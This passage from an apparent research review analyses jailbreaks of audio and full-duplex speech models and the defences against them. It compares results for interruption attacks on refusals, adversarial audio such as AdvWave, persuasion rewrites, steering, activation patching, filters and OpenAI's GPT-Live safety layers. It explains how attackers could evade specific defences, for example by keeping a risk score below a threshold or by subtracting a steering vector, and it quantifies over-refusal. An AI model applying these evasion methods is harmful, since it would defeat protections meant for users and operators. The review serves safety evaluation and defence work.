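A good argument for open weights is that outsiders need them to find and repair many of these faults. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) uses Qwen2-Audio for its detailed experiments because researchers can inspect it. The researchers who developed the hijacking attacks reported them to Microsoft and Mistral, and the *AudioJailbreak* team told Meta that its Llama Guard filter had missed the bystander attack. Others have built defences. Zhang and colleagues trained a more robust speech tokeniser partly on examples of their own attack, *TransferBreaker* retrains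 recognisers to resist inherited weaknesses, and *AEGIS* (2026) uses models' internal signals to guard against jailbreaks. Amazon, by contrast, withheld the *SpeechGuard* models for fear of misuse and acknowledged in the paper that this limits replication.

Closed weights may also make a model look more robust than it is. Changes computed on other models had a 0% success rate against GPT-4o Audio, but that doesn't show how the model would fare against someone who had stolen its weights, which only OpenAI can test.

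The reply is more convincing for hijacking than for deliberate misuse. A company that hosts an open model wants to protect its customers and can install a fix, but a person who downloads a model to get harmful help has no reason to install one, and the developer can't recall copies already downloaded.

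## Does interrupting a model while it speaks weaken its refusals?

Interrupting a full-duplex model can weaken its refusals, but the evidence comes mainly from two versions of one model. In both, most of the effect came from what the interrupter said, and a smaller part came from saying it while the model was still speaking. Other models barely changed or gave fewer harmful answers, possibly because the interruption cut them off.

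A full-duplex model takes in new sound at every step, even while it speaks, so a user can interrupt it halfway through a refusal. The rest of its response then depends on the interruption as well as the original request. Turn-based text evaluations can't test this, because the model finishes its refusal before the user can reply.

### Refusals that shape only the first words

Research on text models gives a reason to expect that interruptions could weaken refusals. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. They compared safety-trained models with the pre-trained models they were built from, and found that the two differed most in their predictions for the opening tokens of an answer to a harmful request. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize"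 in 96.1% of its responses to 330 such requests.

Whether a model refuses depends largely on the first few words of its answer. The pre-trained Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with an apology and the words "but I cannot". When they started a safety-trained model's answer with the first few tokens of a harmful one, the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

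Qi and colleagues attribute this shallowness to the training examples, which almost never show a model starting to help and then refusing. Preference training doesn't correct this, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces the harmful openings that training would penalise. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats the shallowness as a known property of current models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), however, reports that if researchers insert the marker that normally opens the model's turn into a half-finished harmful answer, the model's internal vectors show the harm more clearly the longer the answer is. The model apparently still detects the harm but doesn't act on it.

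It is unclear how this applies to interruptions. A user who interrupts can't edit the model's words, and if the model has already apologised, that opening should keep the rest of its answer safe. But the interruption may lead the model to abandon that sentence and start another, and it would then have to refuse again.

### Talking over a refusal

*DuplexJail* (Roh, Chandran and colleagues, 2026) tested four open full-duplex models on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench. It tested PersonaPlex and PersonaPlex-RL, a version that Ohashi and colleagues trained for better timing on the Seamless recordings. It also tested FLM-Audio and BayLing-Duplex, which, according to Fukuda and colleagues, handles the user's speech and its own text and speech in a single model.

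The attack consists of a short recorded sentence that works with any request. Roh and colleagues used three such sentences, all of which treat the answer as already under way and leave the model to continue it. They played the sentence at one of five points:

- as the request ended
- half a second later
- one second later
- as soon as a refusal phrase appeared in the text that the model generates alongside its speech
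- after the model had finished its response and stayed silent for 0.9 seconds, as an ordinary follow-up

Each test ran three times. Whisper transcribed the whole response, and HarmBench's classifier labeled it. The table shows the average attack success rates on AdvBench, in percent, for the most effective sentence. BayLing-Duplex has no result for the refusal-phrase condition because its text wasn't available while it spoke.

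| Model | No attack | As request ends | After 0.5 s | After 1 s | At refusal phrase | After response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 6.5 | 29.3 | 38.2 | 40.3 | 35.6 | 31.2 |
| PersonaPlex-RL | 9.4 | 39.9 | 46.2 | 48.7 | 48.6 | 37.9 |
| FLM-Audio | 19.3 | 15.1 | 13.3 | 18.6 | 18.7 | 20.2 |
| BayLing-Duplex | 41.2 | 34.2 | 21.6 | 15.3 | – | 40.3 |

An interruption after one second raised harmful responses from about 34 to about 210 out of 520 for PersonaPlex, and from about 49 to about 253 for PersonaPlex-RL. In recordings without an attack, both models always began speaking within half a second of the request, so these interruptions probably overlapped with their answers.

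The rates cover whole responses, so they don't directly count refusals that were followed by harmful content, but they do imply a minimum. PersonaPlex produced a refusal phrase, which triggered the interruption, in about 84% of AdvBench trials, so about 83 requests went uninterrupted. About 185 of its responses in that condition were harmful. Even if all 83 uninterrupted responses were harmful, about 100 others must have contained both a refusal phrase and harmful content. For PersonaPlex-RL, the minimum is about 170.

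### The words or the timing?

Most of the increase in attack success rate doesn't depend on interrupting the model. When Roh and colleagues let PersonaPlex finish its refusal and then played the same sentence, the rate still rose from 6.5% to 31.2%. That is about three quarters of the increase they got by interrupting after one second, and the proportion is almost the same for PersonaPlex-RL. Researchers could look for this weakness using a text test with a second turn.

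Interrupting added another 9 points for PersonaPlex and 11 for PersonaPlex-RL. These differences are much larger than the variation between runs, so timing probably mattered on AdvBench. The effect was greatest at around one second, and both models stayed above their normal rates even when the sentence came as late as ten seconds after the request.

But interruption alone isn't enough to break a refusal. Before the main tests, Roh and colleagues tried various sentences on PersonaPlex and reported results for eight. Four of the eight made harmful responses less common. Pleading with the model, for example, cut the rate from 6.2% to zero.

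They chose the three sentences for the main tests by how well they worked on PersonaPlex with AdvBench requests, which makes the AdvBench results somewhat flattering to the attack. HarmBench, which played no part in that choice, is a fairer test, and the results are weaker:

| Model | No attack | As request ends | After 0.5 s | After 1 s | At refusal phrase | After response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
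| PersonaPlex | 11.0 | 19.5 | 25.7 | 20.5 | 22.2 | 23.7 |
| PersonaPlex-RL | 14.7 | 30.2 | 27.0 | 24.8 | 30.2 | 28.3 |
| FLM-Audio | 6.5 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| BayLing-Duplex | 31.3 | 20.0 | 13.7 | 8.8 | – | 25.7 |

The attack still roughly doubled the rate for both PersonaPlex models, but interrupting had no clear advantage over waiting. The attacker's best result on PersonaPlex, 25.7%, is only two points above the ordinary follow-up, and that condition varied by more than four points between runs. The evidence for a weakness specific to interruptions therefore comes mainly from AdvBench.

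FLM-Audio was vulnerable to a different sentence, which raised the attack success rate from 19.3% to 29.6% on AdvBench and from 6.5% to 20.2% on HarmBench when played half a second after the request. However, FLM-Audio is slower to respond, and in recordings without an attack it had started speaking by that point only 5.4% of the time, so the sentence mostly acted as an addition to the request. When the same sentence was played one second after the request, by which time the model would usually have been speaking, both rates were slightly lower than without it.

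### A safety instruction for two of the four

Roh and colleagues gave both PersonaPlex models a written instruction to refuse anything harmful, dangerous, illegal or unethical. FLM-Audio's released interface doesn't accept such instructions, and BayLing-Duplex failed to generate proper output when it received one. This makes it unfair to compare PersonaPlex's much safer rate without an attack (6.5%) with BayLing-Duplex's (41.2%), so Roh and colleagues compare each model only with its own normal rate.

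The instruction may account for most of PersonaPlex's refusals. *SteerDuplex* (Tyagi, Selvakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that PersonaPlex refused 5.3% of the AdvBench requests in VoiceBench. In *DuplexJail*, it produced a refusal phrase in about 84% of the trials. *SteerDuplex* doesn't state which instruction PersonaPlex received, and the voices differ too. It reports 68.2% for Moshi, compared with 44% in the original VoiceBench results, so the set-up clearly matters. Still, a gap of almost 80 points would be hard to explain by different voices alone. PersonaPlex's developers also built it to follow written roles, and *PersonaPlex* (2026) reports that it averaged 4.48 on a test of role adherence and instruction following, compared with 1.75 for Moshi.

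If the refusals come mainly from the instruction, *DuplexJail* shows that a user's speech can override an operator's instruction. That is an important weakness because many operators rely on such instructions, but refusals learned in training might hold up better or worse. Testing PersonaPlex without the instruction wouldn't help much, because the model might already answer so many harmful requests that an attack could add few more.

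PersonaPlex and PersonaPlex-RL received the same instruction, so their results are easier to compare. Without an attack, PersonaPlex-RL did slightly worse than PersonaPlex on both benchmarks. When interrupted after one second on AdvBench, it did 8 points worse. In tests by Ohashi and colleagues, the training that produced PersonaPlex-RL had barely changed PersonaPlex's safety rating.

PersonaPlex-RL was also worse when the sentence came after its response, by 7 points on AdvBench and 5 on HarmBench. It seems to be easier to steer in general, so training to respond promptly to interruptions may not fully explain the result. Ohashi and colleagues warn that training for better interaction can reduce safety.

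### When an interruption seems to help

BayLing-Duplex's harmful responses on AdvBench fell from about 214 to about 80 when it was interrupted after one second. Roh and colleagues caution that the drop doesn't show the model became safer, because the interruption may have silenced it or cut its answer short.

They don't report how many answers stopped early, but the results fit that explanation. All three sentences lowered the rate by similar amounts, so the wording hardly mattered. A sentence played as the request ended, when there was probably less speech to cut off, lowered the rate by only 7 points. Playing it after the response made almost no difference on AdvBench.

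Testing harmless requests would help settle the question. If interruptions also stopped BayLing-Duplex from answering those, the fall would have little to do with refusing. *DuplexJail* includes no such requests, but *When Intent Arrives Late* (Xiao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses them in a related test in which the model may start speaking too soon.

In their test, the user begins a request that could turn out to be harmless or harmful, such as one for help with a news piece, then pauses for up to 1.5 seconds before finishing it. Full-duplex models often take the pause as their cue to speak. Xiao and colleagues wrote 98 of these openings and gave each a harmless and a harmful ending. A judge then decided whether the model had accepted the request and begun to help, even if it didn't finish. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model began to help with, first without a pause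 and then with the longest one:

| Model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 60.2 → 73.5 | 99.0 → 100 |
| Moshi | 31.6 → 42.9 | 61.2 → 59.2 |
| VoiceChat-11B | 3.1 → 12.2 | 76.5 → 80.6 |
| FLM-Audio | 45.9 → 18.4 | 72.4 → 37.8 |

With the pause, FLM-Audio helped with far fewer harmful requests, but mostly because it responded less to everything. It also stopped helping with nearly half of the harmless requests it had previously accepted. BayLing-Duplex may also be responding less to everything when it is interrupted.

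The other three models helped with 9 to 13 more harmful requests while remaining about as willing to help with harmless ones. To check whether silence alone caused this, Xiao and colleagues took 25 of the requests and moved the pause to after the harm had become clear. PersonaPlex began to help with 13 of the 25 without a pause, 20 with a pause before the harmful part, and 15 with a pause after it. For VoiceChat-11B, the counts in the same order were 1, 5 and 2. For Moshi, moving the pause changed the count by only one request. All of these numbers are small.

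This result fits the idea of shallow refusals quite well. If a model agrees to help before it has heard the harmful part of a request, its answer already begins with the kind of opening that Qi and colleagues inserted by hand. However, the timing measure doesn't show what the models said first, so they may have only murmured or asked a question.

### Interruptions without a jailbreak

Two broader benchmarks found little effect from interruptions, but neither used them to undermine a refusal. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *MTR-DuplexBench*, held 100 conversations with each system, each made up of ten harmful requests chosen at random from AdvBench. In one version, the user waited for each response to end. In the other, the next request arrived when the model was between a quarter and halfway through its response. The average refusal rates over ten rounds were:

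| System | User waits (%) | User interrupts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 91.0 | 90.7 |
| Freeze-Omni | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| VocalNet | 99.1 | 99.4 |
| Cascade with GPT-4o | 97.2 | 97.8 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the systems are robust to interruption, which is true in a narrow sense. The interrupting speech is a new harmful request, and the judge scores the response to that request. The test therefore shows that models still refuse new requests after an interruption, but not whether they maintain the refusal that was interrupted. Of the four systems, only Moshi and Freeze-Omni are full-duplex. For the other two, the researchers assumed that the system would stop speaking as soon as the user started.

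The judge also makes the refusal rates look high because it is instructed to ignore any refusal and decide whether the response contains anything that would fulfil the request. A useless answer therefore counts as a refusal. In the original VoiceBench results, Moshi refused only 44% of the same recordings. In Zhang and colleagues' separate test of harmless questions, Moshi's success rate fell from 68% in the first round to an average of 42% over ten rounds, so many of its "refusals" may be confused replies.

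*Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark Ohashi and colleagues used for their live safety conversations, comes closer to a real argument between user and model. GPT-Realtime plays the user and works through a series of goals, repeating or rephrasing a request until the model being tested satisfies it. To earn the full safety score of 5, the tested model has to refuse, offer a safe alternative, and hold its position when the user talks over it.

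Lin and colleagues ran the test with a slow examiner, which waits for the model to finish or pause, and a fast one, which may interrupt. Freeze-Omni scored 4.27 with the slow examiner and 3.94 with the fast one. GPT-Realtime, which also served as the examiner, scored 4.53 and 4.44, while Moshi did slightly better with the fast examiner, scoring 3.51 and 3.67. Interruptions had no consistent effect on the scores. The fast examiner interrupts mainly to move on after the model has met a goal, or to murmur encouragement, so it puts little extra pressure on the model to abandon a refusal.

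These differences are also small compared with those between research groups. Ohashi and colleagues gave Moshi 2.72 with a fast examiner, almost a full point below Lin's score, and Tyagi and colleagues gave it 2.68 with a slow examiner. The groups used different settings, and Tyagi's group also used a different judge. Lin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between their judge's safety scores and those of human raters, which is good enough for broad comparisons but not for separating scores a few tenths of a point apart.

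Tyagi and colleagues found a much larger difference when they trained Moshi further on a mixture of data that included safety examples. The resulting model scored 4.65 for safety with the slow examiner, compared with 2.68 for the original, so Moshi's design doesn't prevent it from maintaining a refusal over several turns. They didn't test the new model against jailbreaks like those in *DuplexJail*, which put much more pressure on a refusal.

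## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Several defences stop most of the attacks researchers have tried on them. The usual drawback is over-refusal, because models that block more jailbreaks also tend to refuse more harmless requests. Few tests involve an attacker who knows about the defence, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it without most defences.

### Training on safety data

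The most direct defence is to train the model on harmful requests paired with good refusals, as Tyagi and colleagues did with Moshi. This works well for plain requests but much less well against adversarial changes to the audio. Amazon trained its *SpeechGuard* models to refuse using spoken examples, but an attacker with access to their weights still defeated more than 90% of their refusals.

In *Rebellion*, Huang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) looked for a stronger kind of training by teaching Qwen2-Audio to reason in writing before it answers. They trained it on 1,000 safety examples, in which the reasoning leads to a safe answer, and 2,000 harmless ones. They then tested it on plain harmful requests, subtle rewordings, and a version of the AdvWave attack that adds a few seconds of computed sound to the request. The sound is meant to make the model skip its reasoning and begin its answer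 with "Sure".

Ordinary training on these examples stopped the plain requests but not the other attacks. Huang and colleagues suspected that the added sound shifts the model's internal vectors away from those of the plain request, into a region where the model hasn't learned to refuse. At each training step, Rebellion therefore estimates which small shift would do most damage to the refusals, and trains the model to refuse in spite of it. In symbols, it looks for the weights w that minimise

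max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of [α × S(w, ε) + (1 − α) × H(w)]

where ε is the shift, ρ limits its size, S is the model's error on the safety examples after the shift, H is its error on the harmless examples, and α sets how much safety counts. The table gives the share of harmful answers and the accuracy on two sets of ordinary questions, all in percent:

| | Plain requests | Reworded | AdvWave, 3 seconds | AdvWave, 12 seconds | Maths accuracy | Biology accuracy |
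|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12.3 | 68.6 | 90.0 | – | 5.4 | 28.0 |
| Ordinary training | 0 | 50.6 | 26.3 | 90.0 | 36.3 | 43.6 |
| Rebellion | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 32.5 | 36.3 | 46.1 |

Giving the safety examples more weight in ordinary training helped with the reworded requests but not with AdvWave. When the safety examples were given all the weight, the rate of harmful answers to reworded requests fell to 0.6%, but AdvWave succeeded 87.5% of the time.

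The 12-second attack made 65% of the Rebellion model's answers begin with "Sure", but at least half of those contained no harmful help. In the example Huang and colleagues give, the model agrees to write a virus, starts reasoning about its safety rules, and then refuses. Qi and colleagues found that models rarely learn this kind of recovery from ordinary safety training.

The evidence comes from one model and a small test. All the AdvWave results are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests 80 requests, so Rebellion's 1.3% is probably a single successful attack. More importantly, Huang and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal. Maths and biology questions don't resemble harmful requests, so a model could answer them normally and still refuse anything that sounds slightly suspicious, which would also give it a score of zero on the reworded requests.

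### Changing the model's internal signals

A defender can also leave the weights alone and alter the vectors inside the model while it processes a request.

#### Undoing the effect of noise

*SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) is a defence of this kind against computed noise. Noise disturbs some of a model's neurons, its individual computing units, far more than others. SPIRIT ranks the neurons by how much their activity changes and overwrites the values of the most sensitive ones with those that a clean recording would produce, a technique called activation patching.

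The researchers tested it on attacks that had been effective against Qwen2-Audio, and compared it with simpler defences. The table also shows how good the model's answers to ordinary audio questions were, and its word error rate when transcribing clear speech:

| Defence | Attacks resisted (%) | Answer quality (out of 10) | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 6.77 | 2.64 |
| Add quiet random noise | 97.6 | 5.96 | 7.25 |
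| Remove noise from the recording | 99.2 | 6.28 | 3.40 |
| Patch 5% of the backbone's neurons | 96.3 | 6.80 | 3.15 |
| Patch 20% of the backbone's neurons | 99.1 | 6.83 | 3.66 |

The columns describe two different set-ups for patching, so patching may be a weaker choice than it looks. Djanibekov and colleagues counted the attacks resisted using the real clean version of the attacker's recording, which a defender normally doesn't have, but measured quality using a copy from a noise-removal program. Patching from the program's copy would probably stop most attacks too, since noise removal alone stopped 99.2%, but they didn't test it. Patching's advantage over plain noise removal is therefore about half a point of answer quality, with no clear gain in safety. Patching also triples the computation needed for each answer, which is a serious drawback in live conversation.

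The study used phrase matching to decide which attacks had failed, so a nonsensical answer could count as a success for the defence. One variant added a constant to 0.1% of the audio encoder's neurons and resisted every attack by this measure. However, it also raised the word error rate to 86%, so the model could hardly understand speech.

#### Steering towards refusal

Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal vectors to push its answers in a chosen direction. In text models, researchers can find a useful vector by comparing the average vectors for harmful and harmless requests. In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that using the same method with speech raised Qwen2-Audio's rate of harmful answers from 51.6% to 84.0% on one set of requests. They attribute this to the distance between the two groups of vectors. On a scale where 1 means the same structure, harmful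 and harmless requests scored 0.67 in text but 0.06 in speech.

SARSteer therefore takes its direction from text, in three steps:

1. Give the model 100 harmful spoken requests, with and without the typed words "I cannot assist with that." The average difference between the internal vectors, v, points towards refusal.
2. Find the ten main directions in which the vectors for 100 harmless requests vary, and remove from v whatever lies along them. If the columns of U are those ten directions, this leaves v⊥ = v − UUᵀv.
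3. Add a tenth of v⊥ to the model's internal vectors while it answers.

The second step is meant to limit over-refusal. To test it, Lin and colleagues wrote a harmless twin for each harmful request. For example, the twin of a question about making a fake bank statement asks how to obtain an official one. SARSteer cut Qwen2-Audio's rate of harmful answers from 51.6% to 10.8%, but it did much less for newer models. The next table compares it with AdaShield, a written safety instruction. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, then the share of harmless twins that the model refused:

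| Model | No defence (%) | AdaShield (%) | SARSteer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0 / 0.0 | 25.2 / 54.4 | 31.2 / 0.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2 / 1.0 | 3.6 / 55.2 | 5.2 / 1.6 |
| Voxtral Mini | 34.0 / 0.4 | 2.4 / 54.0 | 30.0 / 0.8 |

AdaShield made Voxtral Mini much safer but useless for half of the harmless twins. SARSteer cost almost nothing and achieved almost nothing.

Many studies underestimate over-refusal because they test for it only on general benchmarks, not on harmless twins. Another written instruction raised Qwen2-Audio's refusals of harmless twins from 21.6% to 63.6%, but raised its refusals on a general benchmark of audio questions only from 1.2% to 2.6%.

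#### Acting on a risk the model has registered

*AEGIS* (September 2026) first examines whether a jailbroken model fails to detect that a disguised request is harmful, or detects the harm and answers anyway. At each layer, the researchers trained a probe, a very simple classifier, to distinguish successful jailbreak requests from harmless requests using the model's internal vectors. They also converted each layer's vectors into predictions for the next word and added up the probability of words that usually open a refusal.

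In Qwen2-Audio, the probes became more accurate in the middle and later layers, but the probability of a refusal stayed near zero throughout. The other five models showed a similar pattern. The paper calls this mismatch the "risk-to-refusal gap" and concludes that the failure comes after the model has detected the risk.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. A probe can show that information is present in a model's vectors, but not that the model uses it or treats it as a sign of danger. The probes might also have detected the disguise, since a role-play or a conversation between several voices differs from an ordinary harmless question in many ways. The paper acknowledges that its measures are only proxies.

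Evidence from other studies is mixed. The damaged versions of Kimi-Audio that refused again when told to could evidently still identify harmful requests, but the open models in Han and colleagues' study mostly failed to recognise the harm in the requests they helped with. The gap between recognising harm and refusing probably exists for some models and some requests, but doesn't explain every jailbreak.

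The defence built on this idea has two parts. A small network called a gate reads a middle layer and gives the request a risk score, g, between 0 and 1. If the score passes a threshold, small add-on networks in the later layers push the model towards refusal. They change each internal vector h to

h + α × g × B(A(h))

where A and B are the trained add-ons and α is the strength of the push, which grows until the model meets a set criterion for refusing. The original weights stay as they were.

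The main comparison uses Qwen2-Audio and three sets of spoken jailbreaks. Two come from AJailBench and JALMBench, and the third, from SACRED-Bench, hides harmful requests in conversations between several speakers. For each test, the researchers trained AEGIS only on the other two benchmarks. The table gives the share of unsafe answers, and the change in refusals of harmless requests in percentage points:

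| Defence | AJailBench (%) | JALMBench (%) | SACRED-Bench (%) | Change in over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.55 | 16.70 | 42.45 | – |
| Process the speech with Whisper first | 12.15 | 31.09 | 3.17 | +1.4 |
| Written safety instruction | 9.73 | 26.96 | 33.94 | +12.0 |
| SARSteer | 4.43 | 6.13 | 26.91 | +41.6 |
| AEGIS without its gate | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.2 | +21.9 |
| AEGIS | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | +5.3 |

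AEGIS kept unsafe answers below 1% on all three benchmarks. The gate applies the add-ons only when the risk score is high, which avoided most of the extra refusals but didn't make the model much safer.

AEGIS raised Qwen2-Audio's refusal rate on the harmless requests in this test by 5.3 points, from 36.8% to about 42%. Voxtral Small's rate quadrupled from 3.2% to 12.8%, yet the model still gave unsafe answers to 10.3% of AJailBench requests and 13.2% of JALMBench requests. Across all six models, AEGIS cut the average unsafe rate from 17.9% to 2.6% on benchmarks left out of its training. The abstract's figure of 0.4% is for models trained on other examples from the same benchmark.

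SARSteer's rise of 41.6 points is hard to reconcile with its developers' own results. The rise implies that Qwen2-Audio refused 78% of the harmless requests, while the scores that Lin and colleagues report imply that it refused at most 40% of the harmless counterparts to their harmful requests. The two teams used different requests, and the AEGIS researchers rebuilt SARSteer with their own data, perhaps with settings that didn't suit it. An independent comparison of the two defences would be more convincing.

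### Checks around the model

Rebellion, SPIRIT, SARSteer and AEGIS all need access to the model's weights. Companies that use someone else's closed model have to rely on measures outside it, such as written instructions and input or output filters.

Peng and colleagues tested three instructions and two output filters, Llama Guard and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, on the 12 models in JALMBench. The next table shows the average attack success rate over plain requests and eight attacks, then the results for two of the strongest attacks, PAP and AdvWave. PAP tries 40 persuasive versions of each request. The version of AdvWave used here doesn't need the target's weights, because a language model rewrites the request up to 30 times based on the target's answers. The last column shows how many more tries successful attacks needed.

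| Defence | Average (%) | PAP (%) | AdvWave (%) | Extra tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7 | 90.4 | 96.2 | – |
| Llama Guard (filter) | 35.7 | 82.1 | 81.0 | +119% |
| Azure (filter) | 43.1 | 84.2 | 80.6 | +72% |
| AdaShield (instruction) | 34.1 | 57.2 | 75.9 | +64% |
| FigStep (instruction) | 40.5 | 74.6 | 78.6 | +32% |
| JailbreakBench (instruction) | 43.7 | 82.5 | 84.4 | +16% |

Llama Guard cut the rate of harmful answers to plain requests from 21.5% to 0.4%, but the AdvWave attack still succeeded four times out of five. A filter that stops most individual attempts can fail against someone who keeps rewording the request. Even so, a filter that doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs is useful to a company that limits or monitors its users.

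Peng and colleagues prefer output filters because they barely changed the models' accuracy on 455 multiple-choice questions, whereas AdaShield lowered it by as much as 6.3 points. But these questions test common knowledge, and over-refusal rarely shows up on such harmless material. The true loss of usefulness from AdaShield is probably closer to the refusal rate of three newer models, which refused about 54% of the harmless counterparts to harmful requests.

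Feng and colleagues measured over-refusal directly. They compared VoiceShield, a filter that listens to the request before the model does, with a written instruction to refuse dangerous requests. The averages for their ten models, in percent, were:

| | No defence | VoiceShield | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Spoken text jailbreaks | 17.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
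| Role-play | 37.6 | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| Harmful request among harmless tasks | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
| Twenty voices and languages | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 |
| Twenty edited recordings | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1 | 30.7 | 46.1 |

VoiceShield caught nearly all the text jailbreaks read aloud, which tend to include telltale phrases about ignoring rules. It barely affected the attack that searches through voices and languages. Its protection was modest overall, and it nearly doubled over-refusal.

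The written instruction worked much better against every attack except the spoken text jailbreaks. But with it, the models refused almost half of the harmless requests, even though it tells them to answer harmless questions about sensitive topics normally. The study included 200 plain requests, half of them harmless. The number that all ten models answered fell from 23 without a defence to two with the instruction.

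Delay is a smaller problem in this study. VoiceShield took 0.136 seconds per request on a high-end graphics card, and it saved time on requests it blocked because the main model didn't run. The instruction also reduced the wait by making answers shorter. But 0.136 seconds is more than half of the average 0.23-second gap between turns in human conversation. VoiceShield also checked complete recordings, and Feng and colleagues didn't test any full-duplex models, which may start to answer before the user has finished.

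### A commercial system with several layers

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes how the company combines these defences in GPT-Live, a full-duplex model used by the public. OpenAI trained the model to respond safely, using the same infrastructure as for its flagship models. Automatic checks also examine the user's input and the model's output during the conversation. If they detect a possible danger, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, show sources of help in text, or end the call. GPT-Live passes harder tasks to other OpenAI models, which have their own safety training.

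OpenAI tested the model on real recordings from users who had agreed to share them, and on synthetic speech written to probe difficult cases. The card doesn't define its scores, but higher is better and 1 appears to mean that every response was acceptable. The table compares Advanced Voice Mode, the previous system, with GPT-Live-1, the version for paying users:

| Category | Real audio, old → new | Synthetic audio, old → new |
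|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.57 → 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.72 → 0.91 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.76 → 0.97 |
| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.90 → 0.97 |
| Hate | – | 0.87 → 1.00 |
| Gore | – | 0.61 → 0.97 |

The smaller model for free users also improved on illicit behaviour, from 0.60 to 0.94 on real audio. It scored 0.78 for emotional reliance, the same as its predecessor.

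These comparisons overstate the new models' improvement. OpenAI built the tests around cases that the old models had handled badly, so almost any different model would have looked better. The new models' absolute scores are more informative. On synthetic audio, GPT-Live-1 scored at least 0.97 in six of the eight categories.

Real conversations were harder in some respects. GPT-Live-1 scored 0.91 for emotional reliance on synthetic audio but 0.82 on real audio. OpenAI explains that real users are often more ambiguous, talk for longer and are more persistent. It also reports that the fall from 0.88 to 0.82 isn't statistically significant. If the scores are simple proportions, that suggests the category had fewer than about 300 recordings, but the card doesn't include sample sizes. It is also unclear whether the models received the real recordings as audio or as transcripts, because OpenAI mentions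 transcribing the audio before generating a response.

The card also omits most of what readers need to compare GPT-Live with the defences above. It gives no attack success rate for jailbreaks or over-refusal rate. It doesn't report how much delay the live checks add, how often they step in by mistake, or how much of a harmful reply a user hears before the checks interrupt it. It doesn't separate the effect of the checks from that of the training, so outsiders can't tell which contributes more to safety.

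The most interesting figures missing from OpenAI's card are the red-teaming scores for its model before safety training. In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI ran the first round on a capable full-duplex model with no safety training and the external checks turned off, then ran two more as it added protections. The first round led the company to concentrate on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm, while the model already complied with its policies on voice cloning and impersonation. Because the card omits the early model's scores and doesn't describe its backbone, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how much the safety training achieved.

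### When the attacker knows about the defence

Attackers can change their methods once they know which defence is in use. For example, random noise protected Amazon's *SpeechGuard* models well until an attacker planned for it.

Rebellion underwent the most demanding test of the defences here. Huang and colleagues computed a new AdvWave sound for each model they trained, so the attack accounted for the defence's effect on the weights. But they kept the attack's original goal, an answer that opens with "Sure". An attacker who knew that the model tends to reason a second time could aim for a longer harmful opening, or for one that leaves no room for more reasoning.

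Djanibekov and colleagues argue that SPIRIT should also hold against weaker attackers, since theirs had full access to the model. But that attacker computed the noise for the undefended model, and having the model's weights is not the same as knowing about the defence. Noise that survives the removal program might also get past SPIRIT.

Lin and colleagues tested SARSteer against what they call adaptive attacks. One attack added computed noise to requests for Qwen2-Audio, but it was a weak test because, without any defence, the altered requests produced harmful answers only 24.4% of the time, compared with 51.6% for the originals. A rewriting attack was more effective, producing harmful answers from Kimi-Audio for 58% of 50 requests, and SARSteer cut this to 10%. However, the researchers prepared the rewrites as text and then converted them to speech, so the attack probably didn't adapt to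 the steering.

*AEGIS* acknowledges that it tests no attacks aimed at the defence itself. The defence relies on a single risk score, so an attacker with the weights could compute a change to the audio that makes a harmful answer more likely while keeping the score below the threshold.

### What remains after a download

A Rebellion-trained model would keep its refusals when someone else ran it, because safety training is stored in the weights, but further training could remove them. Huang and colleagues didn't test this, but training Kimi-Audio on about 1,500 harmless questions removed most of its refusals.

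A user can leave out AEGIS as easily as a filter or a written instruction, because its gate and add-ons are separate from the original weights. A developer could perhaps build SARSteer's fixed vector into the weights before release, but a user who knew the method could presumably subtract it, or subtract slightly more than was added and weaken the model's original refusals. If OpenAI released GPT-Live's weights, copies would keep the effects of its training but lack the live checks, and OpenAI could not ban abusive users from running them.

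A company running an open model can install a filter and also use defences such as AEGIS that need access to the model's internal vectors. Customers of a closed model can't use those defences unless the provider applies them.
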